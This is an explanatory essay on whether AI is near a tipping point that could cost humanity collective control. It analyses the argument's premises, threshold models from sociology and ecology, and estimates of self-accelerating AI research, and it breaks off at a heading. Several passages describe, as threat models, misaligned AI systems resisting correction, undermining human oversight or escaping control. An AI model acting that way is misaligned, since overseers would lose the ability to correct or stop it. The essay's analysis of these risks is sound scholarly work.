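# The argument that AI is at a tipping point and that humanity could lose collective control of its future

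## The argument and the terms it uses

The tipping-point argument about artificial intelligence (AI) holds that AI is close to a threshold past which change will sustain itself, that humanity will then lose its collective say over its own future, and that people must act before then if they want to do anything about it. Researchers, heads of AI companies and writers on technology have put forward versions of it. In the strict sense, a tipping point is a threshold past which a system's own feedback carries it to a different state without any further push from outside. For example, a canoe that leans a little rights itself, but past a certain angle its own weight rolls it over. This kind of feedback, in which a change causes more change in the same direction, is called positive feedback, whether or not its effects are good.

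Mathematicians proposed the idea long before the technology existed. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long and at some stage to take control. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his fellow mathematician, recalled a conversation about technology that kept accelerating towards an "essential singularity" in history, "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam did not say which of them put it that way, though later writers credit von Neumann. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so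 the machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added the condition that the first machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, did not believe such a machine would be docile. He wrote that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He foresaw "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

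Good's abstract opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He saw the prospect of an intelligence explosion as a reason to hurry, while people who make the tipping-point argument today see it as a reason to prepare or slow down. Their argument must therefore rely on premises that Good did not share.

### What kind of AI, and what kind of control

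An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, text, images or other outputs, and most now learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, so a model that counts as frontier now will be ordinary in a year or two. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight by using tools, creating files, acting on the web and handing tasks to other agents. Agents matter to the argument because they can do research or run a department's paperwork themselves, while a model that only answers questions affects the world through the people who read its answers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical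 system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is a system well beyond the best human minds.

Collective control is humanity's capacity to make, revise and carry out decisions about its future, through its institutions and many separate choices. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition of control in general, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People disagree about whether humanity as a whole has ever had that ability.

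"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed the definitions in use and found that some require only a loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. Bengio and colleagues use a strict definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The tipping-point argument needs a definition that also covers society, in which people can no longer correct or stop what AI systems, or a society run through them, are doing. As Chin and colleagues point out, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If the systems that route a country's food failed and no one could repair them, its inhabitants would lose control of their food supply in this sense without any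 machine gaining it.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. There is a threshold in what AI can do, or in how far people use it.
2. Past the threshold, positive feedback carries change onward without any further decision to push it.
3. The change takes away people's collective control over their future.
4. Getting that control back is impossible or extremely costly.
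5. The threshold is near: years away, not generations.
6. Society is not ready for it.

Therefore, people who want to keep collective control must act before the threshold.

The first premise describes only a milestone without the second. Chess programs overtook the best human players in the 1990s, but this did not lead to runaway improvement, because a program that could beat a champion still could not build its successor.

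Premise 3 moves the argument from speed to power, and many experts who accept rapid progress reject it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over some or most human tasks, in some versions nearly all, but people still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. Under the "dominance" doctrine, AI research accelerates itself and operators keep their machines obedient, so the first actor to reach that point gains overwhelming power over everyone else. The machines escape control altogether only under the "extinction" doctrine. Given the definition of collective control above, the dominance camp does not reject premise 3, because if one government or company rules through obedient machines, the rest of humanity has lost its say.

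The deadline comes from premise 4. If people could recover control with only moderate difficulty, they could wait, watch what AI does and repair the damage. Two terms describe how that option might disappear. Hysteresis means that moving the cause back to the threshold does not restore the old state, and people have to push it back much further. For example, taking away the nudge that capsized the canoe does not right it. Lock-in is a state that sustains itself and is very hard or impossible to leave.

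Premises 5 and 6 are hard to judge separately because a society's readiness depends on both how near the threshold is and the society's adaptation lag, the delay between a new capability and the laws, defences and habits that deal with it. A society with a lag of six years is unready for a threshold four years away but has enough time to prepare for one twenty years away, provided it can tell what to adapt to. Bengio and colleagues do not commit to a view on how near the threshold is. They find it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or level off, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

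Even if all six premises are granted, the conclusion needs two more assumptions. The first is that early action can make a difference, which Vinge partly denied. He thought laws against advanced AI were pointless, because automation gives such a large competitive advantage that anyone who abstains only ensures that someone else gets there first. But he also thought people were free to set the initial conditions of the runaway. The second assumption is that acting early does less harm than waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" here, because policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

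A reader who gives each of the six premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all six together about a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power). At 90% each, the figure is about 53%. Six premises that each look likely therefore do not make the whole chain nearly certain. This does not refute the argument, since a one-in-four chance of permanently losing control would justify a good deal of preparation.

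### Four meanings of "tipping point"

People use "tipping point" to mean a level of AI capability, the start of self-reinforcing change, the date after which it is too late to act, or the loss of control itself. These can be far apart in time, as a hypothetical timeline shows.

| Year | What happens in the invented story | What "tipping point" means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A company trains a model that can do all the work of its own research engineers | A level of capability |
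| 3 | The company and its rivals have handed most of their research to such models, and each generation speeds up work on the next | The start of self-reinforcing change |
| 5 | A new law, if legislators begin on it now, can just take effect in time | The date at which it is too late to act |
| 12 | Governments order a change of course, and nobody is able to carry out the order | The loss of control itself |

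The first gap exists because a model isn't put to work as soon as it can do a job. In this story, testing, contracts and a shortage of computing hardware delay its use by three years. Suppose that by year 7 banks, hospitals and ministries depend on the models so heavily that no government would be willing to withdraw them. Any restriction must be in force by then, so if legislators need two years to pass and enforce one, they must start by year 5. Year 5 is the point of no return, the date after which action can no longer much change the outcome. This point comes earlier if the remedy is slower. If the remedy is a treaty that takes nine years to negotiate and enforce, the point comes two years before the company trains its model.

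Only the event of year 3 is a tipping point in the strict sense. The argument's conclusion is about year 5, the fear behind it is about year 12, and the evidence people usually offer, such as a new record on some test, is relevant at most to year 0. Someone who sees the new model in year 1 and declares that all is lost overlooks four years in which action would still work. It is a worse mistake, in the opposite direction, to see a prosperous society with all its institutions intact in year 8 and conclude that there is plenty of time.

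### A fast version and a slow version

Premise 1 leaves open whether the threshold lies in what AI can do or in how people use it, and the two readings lead to rather different arguments.

In the fast version, AI research speeds itself up. Amadori and colleagues describe how this is expected to happen. At some point AI systems can do most or all of the work of advancing AI, human experts' abilities no longer limit the pace, and even shortages of computing power may ease as AI helps design and produce better chips. The result would be an intelligence explosion, which in current usage means an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Whether this feedback loop accelerates progress depends on the returns to research effort, written *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency (how much a program achieves with a given amount of computing)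 doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Once research is fully automated, progress through software alone accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

This version depends on premise 2. It needs little further argument for premise 6, since legislatures take years to act and could hardly keep up with a loop that repeats in months. Premise 3 needs the added claim that people will be unable to correct the resulting systems, because a steep rise in capability does not by itself take control from anyone. The most common reason given for that claim is that the systems will be misaligned, meaning that their behaviour conflicts with what their developers or society intended. The dominance and extinction camps agree about the loop but disagree about whether people will be able to correct the systems. Anyone who accepts the extinction camp's view will find premise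 4 easy to accept, since systems that can resist correction can also resist an attempt to take control back.

The slow version of the argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The threshold is reached when firms, governments and individuals depend on AI so much that they can no longer do without it. A company that hands decisions to AI saves money, its competitors follow, the employees who knew how to do the work leave, and each year it costs more to go back. Gradual disempowerment is the erosion of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any sudden seizure of power. Chin and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Kulveit and co-authors with working out how incentives could pull each of these three domains away from human preferences. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence.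 If so, the slow version could come true with models not much better than existing ones.

The slow version depends more heavily on different premises. Premise 3 is almost true by definition, because handing over decisions already gives up some control. Premise 4 needs evidence that organisations cannot take the work back. Premise 6 is harder to defend than in the fast version, because if the change takes decades, its defenders must explain why a society that can see it coming would fail to use the time. Nearness matters less, since the process may already be under way. Premise 1 may be unnecessary, because human influence could decline steadily, without crossing a threshold, and end up just as low. But without a threshold the argument sets no deadline, and its conclusion weakens from "act before the threshold" to "acting earlier is easier".

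The fast and slow versions differ in the loop that drives them, and so in the evidence that would count against them. A finding that *r* lies well below 1 would badly damage the fast version but would not affect the slow one. If firms and ministries that had relied on AI for years took the work back without much trouble, only the slow version would be in difficulty. The two versions correspond only loosely to the distinction that Bengio and colleagues draw between active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, and passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI too heavily. A fast loop might produce systems so useful that people hand over decisions willingly, and the extinction doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, covers a sudden takeover by a single system as well as a gradual ceding of control across the economy, politics and social life.

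## How a gradual change can tip a system

The phrase "tipping point" entered the social sciences through research on housing. In the 1950s the political scientist Morton Grodzins used it for the moment when so many Black families had moved into a white neighbourhood in an American city that white families started leaving in large numbers. Schelling (1971) reports in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* that Grodzins gave 20% Black residents as a common estimate of this threshold in some eastern cities. Grodzins also observed that once a neighbourhood had started to change, it seldom changed back.

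Schelling, an economist, wanted to know how individual choices could add up to such an outcome without anyone organising it. Suppose that no resident, Black or white, wants segregation, and that each is willing to live in the minority as long as their own group makes up at least 25% of the neighbourhood. Any mix between 25% and 75% then lasts. If the smaller group slips to 24%, its members begin to leave, each departure shrinks the group's share further, and soon only one group is left. The neighbourhood stays that way because the first person to move back would be the only member of their group there.

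Real residents differ in their tolerance, and Schelling found that the tipping point can then be far from the typical resident's tolerance. Expectations can also move the tipping point. If people leave because they expect others to leave, their expectation helps to tip the neighbourhood. In Russell Woods, a neighbourhood of about 700 houses, the third sale of a house to a Black family convinced everyone that the area would become mixed.

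### A riot that depends on one person

The sociologist Mark Granovetter turned this reasoning into a general model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. In his example, 100 people are standing in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

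If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first window breaks as before, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter notes that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

In Granovetter's model, *r*(*t*) is the share of the crowd rioting at step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the riot stops growing when it reaches a level where *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter took crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and gradually increased the standard deviation. At first the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, it jumped to nearly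 100. The average threshold had not changed, but enough people now had low thresholds to keep the riot growing past the point where it used to stall.

This sensitivity to small differences depends partly on the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to the exact make-up of the group, and so easier to predict. In Granovetter's second crowd, one person joining on a whim would have led the rest to join.

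### An equation with two stable states

The simplest equation that behaves like this is

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here *x* is the state of the system, dx/dt is the speed at which it changes, and *h* is a push from outside. The term +*x* is the positive feedback, which pushes *x* away from zero. The term −*x*³ pushes *x* back toward zero and outweighs the feedback when *x* gets large in either direction. When *h* is zero, the system can rest at −1, 0 or 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable, so the system returns to them after a small disturbance. At 0 the system is unstable, like a ball on top of a hill, and the slightest nudge sends it toward −1 or 1.

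In a lake, for example, *x* could be murkiness and *h* the supply of nutrients from farms, towns or other sources. A clear lake then starts near *x* = −1. Water plants keep the lake clear, but murky water starves them of light, so murkiness causes more murkiness. Added nutrients push the lake towards the murky state. *What Do You Mean, ‘Tipping Point’?* (van Nes, Arani and colleagues, 2016) describes the Dutch lake Veluwemeer, which had been clear for many years. Nutrients built up gradually until, in the late 1960s, the plants died back and the lake turned murky in a runaway change.

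As *h* rises, the clear state and the unstable middle state move towards each other. They merge where the right-hand side of the equation and its slope with respect to *x* are both zero. The slope is 1 − 3*x*², which is zero at *x* = ±1/√3, or about ±0.577. The right-hand side is zero when *h* = *x*³ − *x*, and putting in *x* = −0.577 gives *h* ≈ 0.385. Above that value, the clear state disappears. By symmetry, the murky state disappears when *h* falls below −0.385. The table shows which state the system settles in as *h* slowly rises and then falls back.

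| Outside push *h* | *x* while *h* is rising | *x* while *h* is falling |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| −0.20 | −1.09 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Raising *h* from 0 to 0.38 moves *x* by 0.37, and the next 0.01 moves it by 1.79. Lowering *h* by that 0.01 again barely changes *x*. The lake stays murky even at *h* = 0, where it was clear before, and clears only when *h* falls below −0.385, an effect called hysteresis. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gives the everyday example of water, which can cool below 0 °C without freezing, although ice melts at exactly 0 °C. The paper adds that restoring a murky lake usually means cutting nutrients far below the level that made it murky, or digging out the sediment.

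The system could not tip without the feedback. If the +*x* in the equation were −*x*, there would be only one resting state for each value of *h*, and *x* would follow *h* up and down along the same path.

Van Nes and colleagues distinguish a change in conditions, like the slow rise in *h*, from a blow to the system itself, such as a fire or a severe winter, which pushes it past the unstable state while conditions stay the same. As *h* rises from 0 to 0.38, the distance a blow must move *x* to tip the system shrinks from 1 to 0.11. Researchers hope to detect this loss of resilience before the system tips, though such warning signs can't be used to predict the blow itself.

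A system can also pass its threshold long before it looks different. If *h* goes from 0.38 to 0.39 and stays there, *x* takes about 25 units of time to creep from −0.63 to 0, then only about two more to reach 1.1. During most of the creep, people can still prevent the change. If they bring *h* back to 0.3 before *x* rises above −0.34, the unstable state for that *h*, the system returns to its old side, but after that the same reduction is too late and the system continues to the new side.

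### Evidence from real groups

The models show only that groups could tip. Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, looked for tipping in US census data from 1970 to 2000. For each city they searched for the minority share at which growth in a neighbourhood's white population dropped most sharply. In most cities they found a clear break, at shares between 5% and 20%. In Chicago they used two-thirds of the neighbourhoods to locate the break, at about 5%, and the remaining third to check it. Over the 1970s, neighbourhoods just below that share gained white residents and those just above it lost many. Rents and house prices showed no such break.

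The economist William Easterly had studied the same data in 2005 and concluded that the racial make-up of neighbourhoods changed smoothly. The findings may differ because thresholds vary from place to place. Card and colleagues point out that sharp breaks at slightly different points look like a steep slope once researchers pool the data. Varying thresholds could therefore explain some apparent counterexamples to the theory, but they also make it harder to refute.

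*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a controlled experiment with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired the members of a group, showed both partners the same photograph of a face and asked each to suggest a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they did not. Once each group had settled on a common name, the researchers added confederates who always proposed a different one, varying their share of the group between about 15% and 35%. Minorities smaller than about 25% failed to change the name, while those of 25% or more won over most of the others. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

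This is stronger evidence of a threshold than the housing data, because the researchers set the size of the push themselves. But the 25% figure should not be generalized far, because the participants had no attachment to the name they gave up and earned money for agreeing with one another. Centola and colleagues also expected the critical share to differ between settings.

### Lock-in and the keyboard dispute

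Hysteresis in a lake comes from plants and mud, but in an economy it usually comes from increasing returns, meaning that a product becomes more useful or cheaper as more people adopt it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two technologies, A and B, whose buyers arrive in random order. In an example with invented numbers, half the buyers think A is worth 10 points more than B, the other half think the opposite, and each earlier user of a technology adds one point to its value. As long as neither has a big lead, people buy the one they like best. But once B is more than 10 users ahead, even the people who prefer A buy B, and every sale after that widens the gap. With enough buyers, one technology is certain to reach such a lead, but which one depends on the chance order in which buyers arrive. The winner may be the one that would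 have served people worse in the long run.

David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that this had happened to the typewriter keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. Few typists adopted the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1936, although US Navy experiments suggested that its extra speed would repay the cost of retraining them within ten days.

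Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined those experiments and found that they were badly designed and that there were signs Dvorak, who stood to profit from the result, had been involved in them. A more careful government test in 1956 had found no case for retraining. In later work they argued that history can lead people to one option without that option being worse, and that even a worse option may be sensible to keep if switching would cost more than it gains. They counted lock-in as a failure only when people passed up an available better option that was worth the cost of switching, and they thought such cases rare.

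Their reply weakens QWERTY as an example of harm more than it weakens the mechanism. Even if QWERTY is about as good as its rivals, there is still pressure that keeps offices and typists on one layout. But anyone who predicts lock-in has to show both that people will find it hard to leave and that they would be better off if they could. People can also sometimes switch together when nobody can switch alone. Schelling had mentioned typewriter keyboards and the side of the road people drive on as examples of self-perpetuating customs, and he noted that daylight saving changes everyone's habits at once. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right overnight in 1967.

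### Three curves that look alike at first

Suppose 1% of firms use a new tool and the share doubles every year. After three years it is 8%. In an S-curve with the same initial growth and a ceiling of 100%, the share after three years is 7.5%, and few surveys could detect the difference. After seven years the doubling would give an impossible 128%, while the S-curve has reached 56% and is slowing down. Neither curve contains a threshold. Exponential growth has the same percentage rate throughout, so the apparent "knee" in a chart moves with the chart's scale. The S-curve has a midpoint, but growth starts to slow there.

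True tipping is defined by a change in how the feedback behaves at the threshold. Abrams and colleagues describe the strength of a feedback by its loop gain, *g*, which is how much further change one unit of change causes after one trip around the loop. If *g* is 0.5, a change of 1 leads to a further 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, and the total approaches 2. If *g* is above 1, each round of change is bigger than the last. A system tips when conditions move *g* from below 1 to above 1.

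Melting Arctic sea ice is a positive feedback, but on the figures Abrams and colleagues give, it is too weak to keep itself going. One degree of warming in the Arctic melts about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and the darker water this exposes adds another 0.3 to 0.5 °C. If every further degree had the same effect, the original degree would grow to 1.4 to 2 °C, a serious amplification but not a runaway. According to Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023), only a small subset of positive feedbacks become strong enough to keep themselves going, and those that do eventually reach a limit. For example, an epidemic in which each patient infects four others slows down when most people have caught the disease.

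That limit means that a system which has tipped may also trace an S-curve, so the shape of a chart cannot show whether a system has tipped. A better test is whether the change continues once the outside pressure stops. If the firms in the example use the tool only because a government pays them to, and drop it when the subsidy ends, feedback was not sustaining its use. If use keeps growing without the subsidy, feedback is driving the growth, but this doesn't prove there was a threshold, because the tool may have been able to spread on its own from the first user.

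### Disputes over the term

Scientists disagree about how many of these features a tipping point must have. Van Nes and colleagues object to strict mathematical definitions because nobody can say whether, for example, a financial crisis fits one particular kind of equation. They propose using the term whenever accelerating change caused by a positive feedback drives a system to a new state, and they think writers should specify when they mean something narrower.

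Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, think the term is already used so broadly that it has lost its meaning. Climate researchers apply it to ocean currents, the price of clean energy and food waste. Some of the standard examples also fit the term poorly. The loss of an ice sheet feeds on itself and is irreversible, but it is far from abrupt on a human timescale, and summer sea ice in the Arctic shrinks in proportion to warming. Even the collapse of the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north may have no single threshold. One review put the threshold anywhere between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of warming, and in some climate models the currents collapse in one run and continue in another with identical emissions. The two-state equation suggests how the outcomes could differ, since a small random disturbance can tip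 a system that is close to its limit.

Kopp and colleagues also doubt that talk of tipping points makes people act. They argue that it attracts attention but can make disaster seem inevitable, and that people respond better to threats that are certain and near. They acknowledge that their evidence is thin. In one experiment, some people read about climate change as a series of tipping points and others read about it as a steady process. Both groups ended up with much the same beliefs about whether anyone could control it, which suggests that the framing neither helps nor harms.

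Abrams and colleagues answer by making the definition stricter. They require a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence, and call anything that lacks one of these an important transition instead. Smartphones don't qualify because their spread had network feedbacks and lock-in, but no sharp threshold. They also reply that no single number is right because a threshold usually depends on several conditions at once. The Amazon rainforest might survive the loss of half its trees in a cool, wet climate and collapse after losing a fifth in a hot, dry one. This is a fair answer, but with enough conditions a forecaster can explain away any threshold that the system crosses without tipping.

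Under the broad definition, a burst of AI-driven progress would be a tipping point even if people could easily undo its effects. The tipping-point argument depends on the strict definition, because its fourth premise rules out an easy way back.

### A test for claims about AI

A claim that AI has reached or will reach a tipping point should therefore supply four things:

1. A named variable, which someone could measure, that is supposed to move from one state to another.
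2. A positive feedback on that variable, and a reason to think its gain can exceed 1.
3. A threshold, meaning a level or set of conditions below which the change would die out without a further push.
4. A reason why return is hard, even for people who agree that they want to go back.

The claim about automated AI research at least includes a threshold, an *r* of 1, which many looser claims do not. A change that fails the test creates no deadline, but it may still be large and harmful, as the slow loss of an ice sheet would be even if researchers stopped calling it a tipping point.

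Someone might claim that AI has reached a tipping point in schools. The variable could be the share of pupils who get AI to write their homework essays. A feedback is plausible, because pupils who write their own essays look worse by comparison and may start using AI too. A threshold is less clear, because AI may be so convenient that its use spreads from the first pupil without one. The change also looks fairly easy to reverse, since teachers could have pupils write their essays in class. On these assumptions, the claim fails the last part of the test even if AI writes 90% of the homework.

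## Automated AI research as a self-reinforcing loop

Researchers have since broken Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a loop of separate steps and tried to measure each one. In this loop, AI systems take over research work at the companies that build them. Because a company can run many copies of a system at once, its effective workforce grows. The larger workforce develops better AI software, which lets the company run more copies, or more capable ones, on the computers it already has, and the workforce grows again.

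This is a positive feedback, but a positive feedback can be too weak to sustain itself, as the example of Arctic sea ice showed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that neither half of the loop is automatic. An AI system may get better at general tasks without getting better at whatever is holding research back, and more research may not produce better systems.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that the loop could still lead to runaway AI progress. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. These staff have firsthand knowledge of the work, but their employers also gain when investors believe that AI is about to become far more powerful. The paper concentrates on software, meaning the data, algorithms,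 code and working methods that go into AI, because a company can use improved software in research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

By one estimate, an automated workforce could match 2 million to 200 million human researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than current systems, and that the company would use all its capacity for research and leave none for customers.

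Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips without causing explosive progress. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because it replaces people in a growing share of the work, so each advance speeds up more of the process than the last.

### The condition that r exceeds 1

The standard model of this loop comes from the economics of innovation. *A* is the level of software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and

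growth rate of A = L^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work and some tasks must wait for others. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* slows the same group of researchers by about 24%. Growth therefore slows if the number of human researchers is fixed.

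Under full automation, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same computers, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *L* in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

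With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes about 0.87 of the time of the last. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long. The difference looks small, but it compounds. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, the next ones go like this:

| Doublings of software | Time taken if *r* = 1.5 | Time taken if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
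| 1st to 10th | 35 months | 8 years |
| 11th to 20th | 9 months | 24 years |
| 21st to 30th | 2 months | 67 years |

An *r* below 1 still allows a burst of progress. Suppose automation suddenly multiplies the effective workforce by ten, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.75. Progress becomes four times as fast, then slows by about 10% with each doubling of software efficiency. It stays faster than it was before automation until software is 10,000 times as efficient, which takes about three and a half years instead of the six and a half it would have taken at the original pace.

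### Why the model's infinity is not a prediction

When *r* is 1.5, the times taken by successive doublings add up to a finite total, so the model reaches infinitely many doublings by month 46 and is undefined after that. Nobody expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because AI will reach computational and physical limits. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers there are.

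In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) traces the infinity to a simpler flaw. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. If every trip takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, and each adds only a finite improvement. Software can then grow faster than any exponential, but it can't become infinite.

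Infinitely many generations could pass in a finite time only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough. Generations lasting 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would all be over within two years. If they instead lasted 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit, so infinitely many would never have passed by any date.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the whole loop could shrink this far. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the program that surrounds it and gives it tools, but that program is only a small part of what makes the system good at research. Improving the way a model is trained takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips could take decades. He considers it plausible that progress would first accelerate from human speed towards machine speed, then continue at a steady, much faster exponential rate, and finally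 level off. It would look like an explosion only during the initial acceleration.

Measurements over a short period can't identify the threshold without strong assumptions, because whether growth in Ord's models becomes infinite depends on the whole future path. An *r* above 1 over a few years is evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show how far the acceleration will go. The danger also doesn't depend on growth becoming infinite. If AI made research ten times as fast and the loop then stopped strengthening, people would still have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

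### How large r is

If software and research labour have both grown steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill, who estimated *r* this way in 2025 for three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide, and two of them extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares some of these figures with his own and with earlier ones from Erdil and colleagues and from Davidson and Houlden.

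| What improved | Researchers | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI efficiency, mainly in running models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of the five ranges, the one for language models, lies entirely above 1. The argument is mostly about language models, but a single estimate is limited evidence for it.

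Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of training. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, by which time progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

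The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that *r* stays constant, and that neither computing power nor data limits progress. It also assumes that a more capable system counts as proportionally more researchers, which the authors call potentially questionable. The λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues themselves expect extra researchers to duplicate work, and models of innovation usually cap λ at 1. The cap would matter because the speed of the acceleration depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio. With *r* unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 37 months if λ is 0.6. On the other hand, the calculation starts from the present pace and leaves out any jump when millions of automated researchers join thousands of human ones.

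The paper's supplementary material lists reasons why the true *r* could be lower or higher. It could be lower because past software improvements arrived while companies were rapidly adding computing power, and some of those improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. If computing power stopped growing, such improvements would help less. The true *r* could be higher because most estimates leave out progress made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. Ho and Whitfill also had to approximate research labour by counting the authors who published in a field, which could bias the result either way.

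Tadepalli questions using a single number for software. If many weak researchers could always replace a few excellent ones, then some number of first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds that implausible. He therefore separates efficiency, how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Each has its own version of *r*, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and if only capability improves, the same automated workforce has to cover more tasks.

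To estimate capability, he uses data from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. By Tadepalli's estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still had to do. His central figures are 3.45 for capability, which is well above 1, and 1.07 for efficiency, which is barely above it. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The outcome depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations accelerate when that rate is in the slowest fifth of its range, and 85% do when it is in the fastest fifth. Published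 estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

### What could hold the loop back

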